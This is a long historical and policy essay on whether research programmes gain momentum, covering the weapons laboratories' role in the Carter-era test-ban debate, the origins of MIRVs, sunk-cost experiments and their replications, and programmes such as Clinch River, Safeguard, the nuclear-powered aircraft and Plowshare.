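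*Memorandum From Secretary of Energy Schlesinger* (Schlesinger, 1978) gives the directors' reasons for preferring a three-year ban. A shorter ban would delay the loss of the ability to design weapons, though it would still be hard to motivate good people to stay. The memorandum treats the danger to the stockpile as fairly small, with a low probability of a fault in critical weapons. So the laboratories were worried mainly about their staff, as Agnew had told Kemp. If weapons design depends on skill that people lose without practice, a government that wants to go on designing weapons has to keep its designers busy, so the laboratories' worry was not necessarily selfish.

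### How much the directors mattered

The strongest evidence against Agnew's claim is that Carter did not give up on the treaty that summer. He kept refusing to allow kiloton explosions, which Schlesinger's department and the Joint Chiefs had asked for. In August he told the Indian prime minister, Morarji Desai, that he still wanted a comprehensive ban, and in late September he formally offered the Soviet Union a three-year one. The directors helped shorten the treaty and add conditions to it, but they did not talk Carter out of it.

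Carter delayed the test ban mostly for the sake of SALT II. Any treaty needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and in July his political advisers warned him that submitting a test ban first would start a damaging debate. He decided that SALT was more important and that the test ban "will not come before SALT under any circumstances." In September, Vance and the chief arms control negotiator, Paul Warnke, thought they could finish the remaining work with the Soviet Union in the next round of talks, but Carter chose to wait. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 ended what hope was left for either treaty.

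The Joint Chiefs had also opposed the ban since at least March 1977, according to Leonard. But at Livermore, May apparently told Stone that the laboratory had felt obliged to warn the Joint Chiefs it would resist a ban they were ready to accept. If so, the laboratory changed the Joint Chiefs' minds, which would be much stronger evidence of its power. The Joint Chiefs may have been more flexible in private than on paper, but Stone's account is secondhand and the written record suggests they were not ready to accept a ban.

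These explanations overlap, so it is hard to say how much each one mattered. Schlesinger warned Carter in September about a confrontation with Congress, partly because criticism from the Joint Chiefs and the laboratory directors would fuel the opposition there. One of Carter's advisers had worried in July that disagreement within the administration would make the president look weak. Senators who disliked the treaty could also point out that the people who built the bombs disliked it. The laboratories therefore contributed to the political problem that persuaded Carter to put the ban second.

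Kincade's *Banning nuclear tests*, an article about Carter's loss of nerve, also mentions that the argument shifted from whether the United States could detect Soviet tests to whether its own weapons would still work. The shift suited the laboratories. Outside seismologists could challenge a claim about detection, as Sykes and Evernden later did, but nearly everyone who could judge the reliability of a secret warhead had worked at one of the two laboratories. Jamieson worried about this kind of dependence on insiders.

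The insiders also moved between the laboratories and government. Donald Kerr, the Energy Department official who testified to Congress against the ban in 1978, succeeded Agnew as director of Los Alamos the following year. Nothing suggests that anyone had promised him the post, but Congress had heard about the laboratories' needs from a man who would soon run one of them.

A treaty might still have failed without Agnew and Batzel, since Carter would have faced the same generals and much the same Senate. The directors probably sped up Carter's retreat and gave the other opponents a technical reason that few people could check. They influenced the terms of the decision and perhaps, through the delay, its outcome, but they did not decide it. In July 1982 President Reagan, who agreed with them, ended the negotiations.

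### Do new weapons start with the technologists?

Testing allowed the laboratories to develop new warheads, but someone still had to want them. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued in *Innovation and the Arms Race* (1988) that in the United States the idea for a new weapon usually came from below. He divided the American process into five stages:

1. Technologists in laboratories, companies or the armed forces see a possibility and take it up.
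2. They build a consensus among colleagues and military officers who might use it.
3. They promote it more widely, to senior officials and Congress.
4. An outside threat, real or exaggerated, opens a window for it.
5. Senior leaders endorse it, and production follows.

In his account, the Soviet process ran from the top down. Secrecy and central control stifled most early initiatives, and researchers did only modest preparatory work. Leaders then responded to a foreign weapon by making their own version a priority and directing people and factories to it. His main evidence was the history of short-range nuclear weapons in both countries.

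The model helps show what a research constituency can do. American technologists had more freedom to promote their ideas than Soviet ones, but they still needed a threat and the support of senior leaders. In 1973, Agnew told Congress that a small group from Los Alamos was meeting outside defence experts and "working very aggressively, trying to influence the DoD", the Department of Defense. The laboratory was then interested in the neutron bomb, which kills with radiation and causes less blast damage. Agnew's account describes the model's second and third stages well.

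MIRVs are a harder test. These missiles carry several warheads and release each towards a different target. The United States deployed them on land in 1970 and on submarines in 1971, and the Soviet Union followed in 1975 and 1978.

Herbert York, a former director of Livermore, concluded in 1972 that nobody could have stopped the development of multiple-warhead missiles. Engineers working on space launches had built a rocket stage, Transtage, that could place several satellites in different orbits, and military programmes were developing similar equipment. York thought the result would have been about the same whatever officials decided, because if they had blocked one line of work, the technology would have been developed through another.

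Leitenberg's *The Origin of MIRV* rejects this. In 1961–62, officials planning attacks with the new Minuteman missile found they had more targets than missiles, and multiple warheads could cover the remaining targets. John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, told Congress in 1968 that this was the original purpose of MIRVs. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird testified that the work had begun before anyone knew about the defences around Moscow, contrary to the widespread belief that the United States had built MIRVs to get past Soviet missile defences.

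Robert McNamara, Defense Secretary when the main decisions were made in 1964, had further reasons. He wanted to show that missile defence was futile and was resisting the Joint Chiefs' demands for many more missiles. With MIRVs he could cover more targets without buying more launchers. Leitenberg concludes that "technology supplies the means, not the reasons."

His best comparison is with the Soviet Union. During their first missions to Venus in the early 1960s, Soviet engineers released a second vehicle from a spacecraft in orbit, which required some of the same technology as MIRVs. Yet the Soviet Union did not deploy MIRVs for more than a decade. York's argument should also apply to the Soviet engineers, but it fits their case badly. Evangelista's fits better, because he expected them to wait for instructions from above.

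Some of Leitenberg's own evidence also supports Evangelista on the American side. In the summer of 1964, a company working for the Air Force proposed independently targeted warheads for the Navy's new missile, and that November officials told the Navy to include them. The Joint Chiefs at first preferred a single, larger warhead, and civilian officials reportedly had to educate them about the advantages of several small ones. One of these officials was Harold Brown, who had run Livermore before he joined the Pentagon. So the military demand for MIRVs was not entirely independent of the technologists, just as Draper had helped to create the demand for accurate missiles.

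Ted Greenwood's *Making the MIRV* (1975), one of the studies Leitenberg relies on, gives a less tidy explanation than York, Leitenberg or Evangelista. Greenwood found that technical opportunity, rivalry between organisations, senior officials' preferences and uncertainty about the Soviet Union all played a part. Different groups wanted MIRVs for different reasons, so few people in government had a motive to oppose them. This seems the best reading. The technologists started early and persuaded some important people, but they were offering a weapon that would help several powerful officials with problems they already had.

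MIRVs did later prove somewhat resistant to change. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences, which removed the reason officials had most often given in public for building MIRVs. The physicist Richard Garwin, who advised the government on weapons, recalled that the government never really considered giving them up. Momentum would explain this, but so would Leitenberg's argument that the main purpose had always been to hit more targets.

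The history of MIRVs also helps explain why the laboratories rarely had to fight a test ban alone. According to Burr, the Pentagon opposed a ban especially sharply under President Johnson because it would have hindered the development of weapons such as MIRVs. The military already wanted these weapons and needed more tests to develop them.

### What the laboratories accepted in the 1990s

The United States carried out its last nuclear test explosion in September 1992. Congress then imposed a moratorium, which President Clinton extended. In September 1993, as China was preparing a test, the Department of Energy's *Memorandum for the President of the United States* (1993) called for urgent action to reinforce Clinton's commitment to the moratorium. Fifteen years earlier, the department's head had brought Agnew and Batzel to the White House to argue for more tests.

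In August 1995 Clinton announced that he would seek a ban on all nuclear explosions, however small. He said the laboratory directors had assured him they could maintain the stockpile without testing if the government paid for a programme called stockpile stewardship. Scientists would take old warheads apart, study how the materials aged, and use laboratory experiments and supercomputers to predict how the weapons would behave. By the end of the decade the government was spending about $4.5 billion a year on the weapons complex, and Livermore was building the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser to recreate some of the conditions inside a nuclear explosion.

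Parts of this arrangement had been proposed in 1978. Vance had suggested computer simulation and better quality checks as an alternative to larger experiments, and Agnew had told Kemp that the laboratories could look after the stockpile for at least ten years if they had ample money. A cynical reading is that the research constituency cared about its staff, budget and standing, and could accept an end to explosions once the government finally offered enough to protect all three.

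By Clinton's time, the Soviet Union had also dissolved, the armed forces were not asking for new warheads, and computers were far more powerful than in 1978. A sincere director might have opposed a test ban under Carter and supported one under Clinton on purely technical grounds. Both readings probably have some truth, though nobody tested whether the directors would have agreed without the money.

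For a funder, the deal is fairly encouraging evidence that a constituency can be separated from a particular activity. But it was expensive, and partly a way to preserve the design skills that MacKenzie and Spinardi thought could fade if testing stopped.

The laboratories' support for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty was, in Burr's words, lukewarm at best. Clinton signed the treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in October 1999, with 48 votes in favour and 51 against. Ratification needed a two-thirds majority, or 67 votes. Arguments about verification had persisted, and Republican opponents had forced the vote before the administration had made a serious case for the treaty. More enthusiasm from the laboratories would have helped, but it is hard to believe it would have closed so large a gap. By 2010 the laboratories were questioning whether programmes to extend the life of old warheads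 were adequate, although JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government, had concluded that the weapons could last for decades with proper care.

The most recent call to resume testing came from President Donald Trump, who said in October 2025 that he had ordered tests of nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. A few days later his Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, said that the tests he had in mind would not involve nuclear explosions and that American scientists could simulate those accurately by computer. At the start of 2026, the United States had not ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and had not set off a nuclear test explosion for more than 33 years.

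## Do sunk costs keep failing programmes alive?

Gardiner's point about sunk costs concerns money already spent, and economists usually consider it a mistake to let that money influence a decision. But when the weapons laboratories accepted an end to testing, they were concerned with future budgets, and the billions spent on past tests seem to have mattered little.

### When past spending should count

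Suppose a government has spent $900 million on a reactor that needs another $100 million, and the finished reactor would be worth $150 million. The government would lose $850 million overall by finishing it and $900 million by stopping, so it should finish. If the reactor would be worth only $80 million, finishing would mean losing $920 million, so the government should stop. The $900 million appears in every total, so only the costs and benefits still to come can affect which choice is better.

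A sponsor can be right to finish a project that it should not have started, because the remaining cost usually falls as work proceeds, while the value of the finished product may stay the same.

Past spending can also provide information about a project's prospects. Engineers who have spent $900 million may have solved the hardest problems, which improves the odds for the last $100 million. But if the original budget was only $400 million, their estimate of what remains deserves less trust. Reputation is another legitimate reason to continue, because a government that abandons a joint project may struggle to find partners for the next one. These considerations all concern the future, and the mistake is to continue only because stopping would waste the money already spent.

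### Two experiments about research money

The organisational psychologist Barry Staw tested for this mistake in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), using 240 business students at the University of Illinois. They read about a struggling company with $10 million of extra research money to give to one of its two divisions. Half of the students chose the division themselves, while the others read that another financial officer had already chosen it. All of them saw five years of results, in which either the chosen division had recovered while the other declined, or the reverse. They then divided another $20 million of research money between the two divisions.

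*Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reports that students gave a division they had chosen earlier 64.8% of the new money if that choice had turned out badly, compared with 46.0% if it had turned out well. Bad results had a weaker effect on students who had inherited someone else's choice. Staw concluded that people put more money into a failing project partly to justify their own earlier decision.

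In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) asked American college students to imagine running an airline that was developing a plane invisible to radar. The company had put $10 million into the project, which was 90% complete, when another firm began selling a faster and more economical plane that radar couldn't detect either. Of 48 students, 41 (85%) chose to spend the last 10% of the research funds to finish the plane. Another 60 students read that the rival's plane was already on sale when an employee suggested using the company's last $1 million to start developing one. Only 10 (17%) agreed.

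In a separate test, the students with a sunk cost were also slightly more optimistic, giving their plane a 41% chance of financial success on average, against 34% among those who would be starting from nothing. The sunk-cost effect did not depend entirely on students defending their own decisions. When the story described a company called Acme instead of "you", 37 of 58 students (64%) still wanted Acme to finish its plane, while only 2 of 37 wanted it to start one.

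Arkes and Blumer considered whether students had rejected the new plane because a $1 million aircraft sounded shoddy. They raised its price to $10 million, and again 10 out of 60 accepted. But these students had to pay $10 million for a plane that the first group could finish for $1 million. Neither comparison separates the effect of the money already spent from the effect of the low cost of finishing. The rival's better plane makes it doubtful that finishing was worth even $1 million, but a student who chose to finish because the company might still sell a few planes was not necessarily irrational.

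### What happened when others repeated them

Staw's most striking result, that people gave more money to a failing division than to a successful one, has not held up well. Armstrong and colleagues used his case materials but changed the research money to spending on advertising or product design. They found little sign of the effect across seven comparisons with 365 people, all of whom had made the first choice themselves. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (Economics and Business Review, 2021) kept Staw's research scenario and translated it for 365 Polish speakers, who put more money into the successful division. It made no difference who had chosen it originally.

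Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, followed the original more closely, with 400 people recruited online. Participants did give more to a division they had chosen themselves. After bad results, they gave it 42% of the money if they had made the first choice and 35% if someone else had. But both groups gave more after good results than after bad ones, the opposite of what Staw had found.

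| Study | Share of new money for one's own first choice, after bad results | After good results |
|---|---|---|
| Staw, 1976 | 64.8% | 46.0% |
| Armstrong and colleagues, first experiment | 57.8% | 58.8% |
| Dhanda and colleagues | 42% | 57% |

Psychologists often report such differences as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. Having made the first choice had an effect of 0.49 in Staw's experiment and 0.41 in the one by Dhanda and colleagues. The result from Dhanda and colleagues supports the idea that people favour their own choices, but not the idea that failure makes them spend more than success would.

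Armstrong and colleagues also pointed out that nobody in Staw's experiment had enough information to invest soundly. A division that is losing money may need research more than one that is doing well, so a student could reasonably justify funding either. The experiment shows that people treated their own choices differently from other people's, but it doesn't show who chose badly.

The simpler claim, that people are more willing to continue when they have already spent money, has better support. *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) combined about 100 results and found an average effect size of 0.50. For decisions about whether to continue a project it was 0.44, meaning a typical person with a sunk cost was more willing to continue than about two-thirds of people without one. Training in economics did not clearly reduce the effect. In project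 decisions, the effect was stronger when a long time separated the first investment from the next, which is a concern for programmes that last decades.

But individual results varied widely. In one computer game, players searching for treasure mostly ignored what they had paid to reach an island when deciding whether to keep digging. Roth and colleagues also noted that many experiments had not separated the effect of money already spent from the wish to finish something, a problem that also affects the radar-evading plane experiment.

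Some of the better tests involved real stakes. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) had people work to earn a lottery ticket and then offered to exchange it for one that was plainly better. Most accepted, but 23% kept the worse ticket, so the bias exists outside hypothetical business decisions. About a third of this effect came from people's tendency to value something more because they own it.

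### What a student with a questionnaire doesn't face

In most of these experiments, one person decides alone, in a few minutes, with someone else's hypothetical money. In a government programme, the person who approved the first contract may have left years ago. Several hundred legislators vote on whether to continue, and few of them feel the project was their idea. Contractors employ people in the legislators' districts and can tell the legislators how many jobs a cancellation would eliminate. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* notes that almost no experiments have tested the role of personal responsibility when the decision has real consequences.

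Career incentives make the experiments particularly hard to apply. A manager whose promotion depends on avoiding visible failures may keep a bad project going until it succeeds or she moves to another job. Armstrong and colleagues observed that this can be rational for the manager even though it harms the firm. She may know that the past spending is irrelevant and continue the project to protect her career.

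Legislators can have similar motives. In November 1981 Senators Jeremiah Denton of Alabama and Jim Sasser of Tennessee defended the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, a huge canal project, by arguing that stopping would waste the money already invested. The canal crossed Alabama and would connect Tennessee to the Gulf of Mexico, so both senators had reason to support it regardless of how much had been spent. Arkes and Blumer opened their paper with these speeches as examples of the sunk cost effect. They acknowledged in a footnote that the senators might have had other motives, and suggested that the senators used the sunk cost argument because they thought it would persuade people.

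### Cohen and Noll's technology pork barrel

The economists Linda Cohen and Roger Noll, with several co-authors, examined these political motives in *The Technology Pork Barrel* (1991). "Pork barrel" is American slang for public spending that politicians direct to their own districts. The book studied six federal programmes to develop civilian technologies: a supersonic airliner, communications satellites, the space shuttle, the Clinch River breeder reactor, synthetic fuel from coal and solar cells. It judged the satellite programme a success and found that the solar programme had made real progress before the government cut it. The other four were largely economic failures.

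In their account, a programme gains political support as it grows. Early research is fairly cheap, and the money goes to a few laboratories, so few legislators have much reason to defend it. A large demonstration plant requires steel, pumps, turbines and construction workers, and managers can spread the contracts across many districts. Politicians also face elections every few years, so they prefer to start building early, before researchers know whether the technology will be worth using. The worst problems with cost and performance then tend to emerge during construction, when the programme has the most defenders.

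A simplified example shows why those defenders needn't believe in the technology. Suppose a worthless project will cost another $4.35 billion. The House of Representatives has 435 members, so taxpayers in an average district will pay $10 million of it. A member whose district expects a $20 million contract can tell voters they will come out ahead. If 218 districts each receive slightly more than $10 million, a majority of the House has a local reason to vote for the project, and those contracts take only about half the money. The example counts the whole contract as a benefit, even though the local workers could have been doing something else. But politicians tend to take credit for contracts in much this way.

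The members care only about money that the government hasn't yet spent, so none of this involves a sunk cost. From outside, the result looks just like escalation of commitment, since a programme keeps receiving money even when the evidence no longer supports it, but telling the members that past spending is irrelevant would not change their votes.

### The Clinch River reactor, 1971 to 1983

A breeder reactor turns a common form of uranium, which ordinary reactors mostly can't use as fuel, into plutonium, which they can. It can produce more fuel than it consumes. In the early 1970s American planners expected electricity demand to grow quickly and uranium to become scarce, which would have made breeders valuable despite their high cost. In 1971 President Nixon committed the government to building a demonstration breeder by 1980. The Atomic Energy Commission chose a site on the Clinch River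 at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

| Year | Estimated total cost | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | About $400 million | Nixon makes the breeder a national priority |
| 1972 | $699 million | The government agrees on a plan with two electric utilities |
| 1974 | $1.7 billion | The estimate more than doubles before construction starts |
| 1977 | $2.2 billion | President Carter tries to end the project; Congress keeps funding it |
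| 1981 | $3.2 billion | President Reagan revives it |
| 1982 | $3.6 billion | The House votes 217–196 to end it; the Senate keeps it by one vote |
| 1983 | $4.0 billion | The Senate votes 56–40 against further money, and the project ends |

Inflation explains part of the increase. American consumer prices rose about 2.4-fold between 1972 and 1983, so the 1972 estimate was worth roughly $1.7 billion in 1983 money. The real cost still more than doubled. The General Accounting Office, which audits spending for Congress, used a broader definition of costs and put the eventual total at about $8 billion.

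The utilities had promised a fixed contribution of roughly $250 million, so the government had to pay for nearly all the overruns. Some members of Congress tried to stop the project in 1975, but clear majorities in both chambers supported it. The case for the reactor was already weakening. Electricity demand grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, and utilities cancelled orders for ordinary reactors, so uranium would last longer.

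Carter opposed the reactor because he thought it would be uneconomic and out of date, and because he worried that trade in plutonium would help other countries to build nuclear weapons. In April 1977 his administration suspended the application for a construction licence. That November he vetoed a bill authorising money for the project, but Congress kept funding it through other legislation. For the rest of his term, engineers kept designing the reactor and manufacturers kept making its parts, although nobody had permission to build it.

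This period fits Cohen and Noll's account well. President Carter had serious objections but couldn't stop a programme that had contractors in many states and the support of a powerful senator, Howard Baker of Tennessee. Carter had not started the project, so he had no earlier decision of his own to justify, but Congress did the most to keep it going.

Reagan hadn't started it either. His budget director, David Stockman, had argued against the reactor on economic grounds as a congressman. By 1981 Baker was the Senate majority leader, and the administration needed him to pass its budget. Stockman told the journalist William Greider, in *The Education of David Stockman* (1981), that he had given way because the reactor mattered so much to Baker, and admitted that this was a poor reason. His admission is unusually direct evidence that an official disregarded a fault he had recognised. He did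 so to win votes on other subjects, and the money already spent doesn't seem to have influenced him.

The House science committee voted to end the project in 1981, but the full House narrowly kept it. Environmental groups then joined with conservative opponents of government spending, who disliked subsidising a reactor that private companies wouldn't pay for. Workers began clearing the site in September 1982. After the close votes that December, Congress told the Department of Energy to find more private money. The plan the department produced the next year relied heavily on federal guarantees, so taxpayers would still have carried much of the risk. On 26 October 1983 the Senate refused to continue the project.

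By then the government had spent about $1.7 billion. Support for the project had shrunk as that spending grew, so past spending wasn't enough to secure it. Contracts seem to have kept it going for at least six years after Carter's objections. But even with more than $2 billion still to come, they weren't enough to keep a majority in favour once the cost had reached $4 billion and federal deficits had made every large project a target for cuts.

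### A satellite programme that stopped although it worked

If contracts protect bad programmes, good programmes without many contracts should be vulnerable. Cohen and Noll's example was the Applications Technology Satellites, which NASA began launching in 1966 to test equipment for communications and weather observation. Rocket failures ruined some missions, but others showed that satellites in high orbit could relay television, telephone calls and messages to aircraft.

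In January 1973, under pressure to cut its budget, NASA decided to end most of its research on communications satellites. It had already paid for most of the work on the sixth satellite in the series and launched it in May 1974, but it cancelled the next one. The sixth had an antenna about nine metres across, which allowed small, inexpensive receivers to pick up its signal. The satellite broadcast lessons and medical advice to remote parts of the United States, and then educational programmes to more than 2,000 villages in India.

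Few companies built the satellites, so NASA's programme could offer contracts in only a few districts. Its success also caused political trouble, because a firm that won NASA's money gained an advantage over its competitors, who then had reason to object. Cohen and Noll contrasted this with construction projects whose contracts could satisfy many firms at once.

A more favourable explanation for NASA's decision is that private companies were already selling satellite communications by 1973, so the government could reasonably leave further research to them. But NASA returned to the field within a decade, partly because officials feared Japanese and European firms were catching up. That suggests the industry had not replaced all the research NASA had dropped, though it doesn't prove that stopping was a mistake at the time.

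### Which explanation has better evidence?

For large public programmes, the political explanation has better support than the sunk cost effect. It can explain why Congress defended Clinch River against a president, why Stockman gave way and why a successful satellite programme had too few political supporters. The sunk cost effect does not predict any of these very clearly. Experiments show that past spending can influence an individual's decisions, but the average effect is moderate, the results vary, and the best-known experiment on research spending has only partly replicated.

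Cohen and Noll's evidence has weaknesses too. Six programmes are a small sample, all from one country with an unusually independent legislature. Members with contracts in their districts may have had other reasons for their votes, since districts with nuclear engineers may also have voters who sincerely believe in nuclear power. Cohen and Noll also knew how each programme had ended, so they could choose which political details to emphasise. Their account is difficult to refute because in it contracts sometimes save a programme and sometimes don't.

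The two effects can work together. A senator who wants jobs for his state can't easily use that reason to win over senators from elsewhere, but he may persuade some of them by saying that stopping would waste a billion dollars. Supporters can even plan to spend enough early on that a project becomes hard to stop. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who hoped to get new plants under construction before opponents noticed. Once enough steel and concrete was in the ground, he said, "no one in their right mind will stop us." He may have been counting on people's reluctance to waste money, but building early would also have reduced the remaining cost, which is a sound reason to finish.

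A funder worried about the psychological effect can have someone who didn't make the original decision decide whether to continue. *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross's Prescriptions*, by Barton, Duchon and Dunegan, found conditional support for this kind of advice in a working organisation. But a new official would face the same contractors and legislators, so the change would do little about political pressure. To reduce that pressure, the funder would have to delay the large contracts until research had answered the main questions. Carter's suspension of the licence had part of this effect at Clinch River. Manufacturers kept their orders, but when the Senate voted in 1983, the project was still a cleared site and a collection of parts, with more than half the cost yet to be spent. A nearly finished reactor would have been much harder to abandon, and finishing it might have been the right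 decision.

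## When research finds a serious fault, does the decision follow?

Congress ended Clinch River because of its cost, although nobody had shown that the reactor would fail. A research constituency faces a harder test when experiments or calculations show that its technology won't do the job or will do too much harm. If momentum makes decisions less responsive to evidence, sponsors of large programmes are likely to be slow to act on such findings.

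Research found serious faults in five large American programmes, and several countries tried and dropped radiological weapons. All of these programmes ended, which counts against the claim that research makes lasting use inevitable. They differed in how long sponsors kept funding them after learning of the fault, and in what made the sponsors stop.

### Safeguard, 1969 to 1976

Safeguard was an American system for shooting down nuclear missiles. Long-range interceptors called Spartans would attack warheads above the atmosphere, and faster, short-range Sprints would attack any that got through. President Nixon announced it in March 1969, with plans for up to twelve sites. Some of his officials wanted it to protect Minuteman missile silos from a Soviet attack, while others wanted it to protect the population from a small Chinese attack.

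Spinardi (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard*, puts the cost of the Safeguard missile defence system at more than $30 billion in 2010 money. He treats the case as evidence against overwhelming technological momentum, because Congress closed the finished system almost as soon as it worked, despite twenty years of research on missile defence.

Safeguard's main fault was a design that relied on one large radar at each site to guide the interceptors. It had inherited its radars from Sentinel, a system the Johnson administration had planned against a handful of Chinese missiles. A Soviet attack could destroy a site's radar, or block its view of part of the sky with a high-altitude nuclear explosion, and leave the silos undefended. The Army had asked for two radars at each site but didn't get them.

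Nixon heard about the problem early. Three days before the announcement, his science adviser, Lee DuBridge, passed on the view of the president's scientific advisers that Safeguard could not really do the job. In January 1970 Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, had an Army analysis suggesting that the first two sites would save only 20 of the 1,000 US Minuteman missiles in an all-out attack. That April the main contractor, Bell Laboratories, told the administration that Safeguard would meet its technical specifications but contribute very little to its military purpose.

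Meanwhile, the missiles, radars and software were doing well in tests. The tests checked each part against its specification, but few people thought the specifications matched the conditions of a large nuclear attack. An official could therefore truthfully report good technical progress on a system that the Army expected to fail.

The Senate had already approved construction by the time Bell gave its warning. Outside scientists had testified at length in 1969, most of them against Safeguard. The crucial vote that August was a 50–50 tie, which Vice-President Spiro Agnew broke in Nixon's favour. The White House had also looked for scientists who supported the anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system. Kissinger sent a colleague a "List of Scientists Who Have Unbiased Views on the ABM", which named people who probably favoured it.

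Work in North Dakota went on for years after that, even though Kissinger said privately in January 1971 that the government was "justifying a missile defense which won't work". The 1972 treaty on missile defence limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two sites each, and a 1974 protocol cut that to one, so Safeguard could no longer grow into a better system. The North Dakota site had all 100 of its interceptors by 1 October 1975. The next day the House of Representatives voted to shut it down, after the Pentagon confirmed that a Soviet attack could overwhelm it. The Senate agreed in November.

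Spinardi is right that contractors and soldiers did not keep Safeguard alive, but they made little effort to. Bell wanted to leave the missile defence business. The Army's missile defence agency preferred a new system designed to defend silos, so it could strengthen its case for the replacement by admitting Safeguard's faults. Spinardi also draws on William Walker, who studied nuclear reprocessing in Britain and found that a government project becomes locked in when contracts or international agreements make it hard to leave. Safeguard had no such agreements.

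The weaker claim about momentum fits this case better. Officials knew Safeguard had a serious fault and put it into service anyway, which is the kind of evidence that would support Jamieson's argument. But the pressure came mainly from President Nixon, and many of the people building the system doubted it. Nixon later said he had wanted it as a bargaining chip with the Soviet Union. Spinardi thinks he also wanted to defend the population, at least at first. If Safeguard helped to secure the treaty, it may have been worth some of its cost even though it would have been nearly useless in a war.

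### Fifteen years on a nuclear-powered aircraft

The people behind the nuclear-powered aircraft believed in it much more firmly. The US Air Force began the work in 1946 because it wanted a bomber that could fly for days without refuelling. The jet engines would use a reactor to heat the air instead of burning fuel, either directly or through liquid metal. The reactor had to be small and extremely hot, and the crew needed heavy shielding from its radiation, which made it hard to build an aircraft that flew well.

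In 1948 a group of experts met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to assess the idea of a nuclear-powered bomber. *The Triumph of Political Gravity over Nuclear Flight*, a chapter in a history of the government's Idaho reactor site, reports that they expected the project to take at least 15 years and cost at least $1 billion. They added that guided missiles might have made the bomber obsolete by then, and that a crash would leave the crash site uninhabitable. The General Accounting Office (GAO) later put the total cost at $1.04 billion over 15 years, and no aircraft had flown on nuclear power.

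But the same experts had also thought it very likely that some form of nuclear flight was possible, and the Air Force quoted that instead. Colonel Clyde Gasser, who was working on the project, compares the staff's gloom to a hangover that soon wore off and left most of them more determined (Gasser, 2023, *A Brief Case History of the Air Force Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program*). He admits that one critic, the naval engineer Hyman Rickover, had been right on several points. Rickover had told them to work on reactor materials before designing whole aircraft.

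Over the next decade officials repeatedly cut the programme back and then revived it. In 1953 Defense Secretary Charles Wilson abruptly cancelled plans to fly a reactor-powered version of the B-36 bomber, according to Arnold Air Force Base's *History in Two*. By December the Air Force was telling the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which paid for the reactors, that it urgently needed a long-range bomber and that a nuclear one might be ready by 1960. A formal requirement followed in 1955. The plan for that bomber collapsed at the end of 1956, but in September 1957 builders in Idaho started on a hangar for testing its engines. They finished the $8 million building in July 1959, seven months after the AEC decided not to allow test flights from the site, and nobody ever used the hangar for its purpose.

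The politics resembled those of Clinch River. Aircraft manufacturers and Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy supported the Air Force, while Wilson and the government's budget office resisted. After rumours of cuts in 1953, local leaders in Idaho decided they needed a representative on the Joint Committee. Senator Henry Dworshak told a colleague that people in his state wanted him to join it, and he got the seat.

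In July 1959 the Pentagon's research office, under Herbert York, concluded that no reasonable programme could give the armed forces a dependable nuclear aircraft before about 1970. The engineers had spent $900 million and were still at least four years from an aircraft that could "just barely fly". The office blamed a long search for short cuts to an early flight, which had left little money for developing a better reactor. It opposed a flight programme but wanted the reactor work to continue. York had helped to prevent nuclear-powered flight, although he later argued that nobody could have stopped multiple-warhead missiles.

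President Kennedy ended the programme in March 1961, two months after taking office. He told Congress that a militarily useful aircraft was still a very remote possibility and that a first experimental flight would cost at least another $1 billion. More than 7,000 contractor employees were working on the programme. Its supporters said major progress was close, but Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle* recounts that the doubters had heard such promises before and that the new president listened to them.

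Kennedy's decision came thirteen years after the experts' warning, but stubbornness explains only part of the delay. The engineers had some successes, such as running a jet engine on a reactor's heat alone in 1955, and the experts had not ruled out nuclear flight. Their most damaging point was that something else might be better, and long-range missiles took most of the 1950s to arrive. The spending is harder to defend from 1959, when the Deputy Secretary of Defense said that nuclear aircraft offered no substantial advantage over ordinary ones.

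### Plowshare and the gas nobody could sell

Kennedy could cancel a bomber that only the government would have bought, but Project Plowshare, a search for peaceful uses of nuclear explosions, also needed outside customers. The AEC set it up in 1957, and physicists at Livermore, above all Edward Teller, promoted it, hoping to dig harbours and canals and to crack open rock that held natural gas. Pell (2023), in *“Peaceful” nuclear explosives?*, counts 27 tests between 1961 and 1973.

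One of the first plans, Project Chariot, was to blast a harbour out of the Alaskan coast. The AEC arranged ecological studies only after biologists at the University of Alaska objected. The resulting programme produced 42 studies, which confirmed that radioactive material could pass from lichens to caribou and then to the Inupiat who hunted them. By then, the people of Point Hope, an Inupiat village about 48 kilometres away, had organised against the project. The AEC never set off the explosions, but it never formally cancelled them either. The research had found a serious danger, but because the villagers also opposed the project, it is hard to say how much the finding affected the decision.

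The canal plans went further. In 1964 Congress authorised $17.5 million to study routes for a new sea-level canal across Central America, and nuclear explosives were one option for digging it. Forecasts of the fallout suggested that up to 30,000 people might have to leave their homes. According to *The Nuclear Testing Program*, the evacuation area covered 16,000 square kilometres, and people would have had to stay away for months after the work finished. In 1970 the commission in charge of the study advised the government not to make any decision that depended on nuclear excavation being available.

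The clearest fault appeared in the gas experiments. In December 1967 a 29-kiloton explosion under New Mexico, called Gasbuggy, raised gas production to six to eight times its earlier rate, according to LLNL's *The Plowshare Program*, the Livermore laboratory's own account. But the gas contained tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that the engineers could not filter out. Before the test, a Livermore representative had told a public meeting that the gas would need diluting before anyone could use it freely. El Paso Natural Gas, the company involved, never sold any of it.

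Two more gas experiments followed. The 1969 Rulison test in Colorado released as much gas in a month as the region normally produced in about six years, but the AEC would not let the company sell it. The 1973 Rio Blanco test set off three explosives in one well, but they failed to create one connected cavity. Regulators stopped the sale of that gas too. Companies had agreed to pay 90% of the planned cost of Rulison and 85% of Rio Blanco's, and earned nothing from either.

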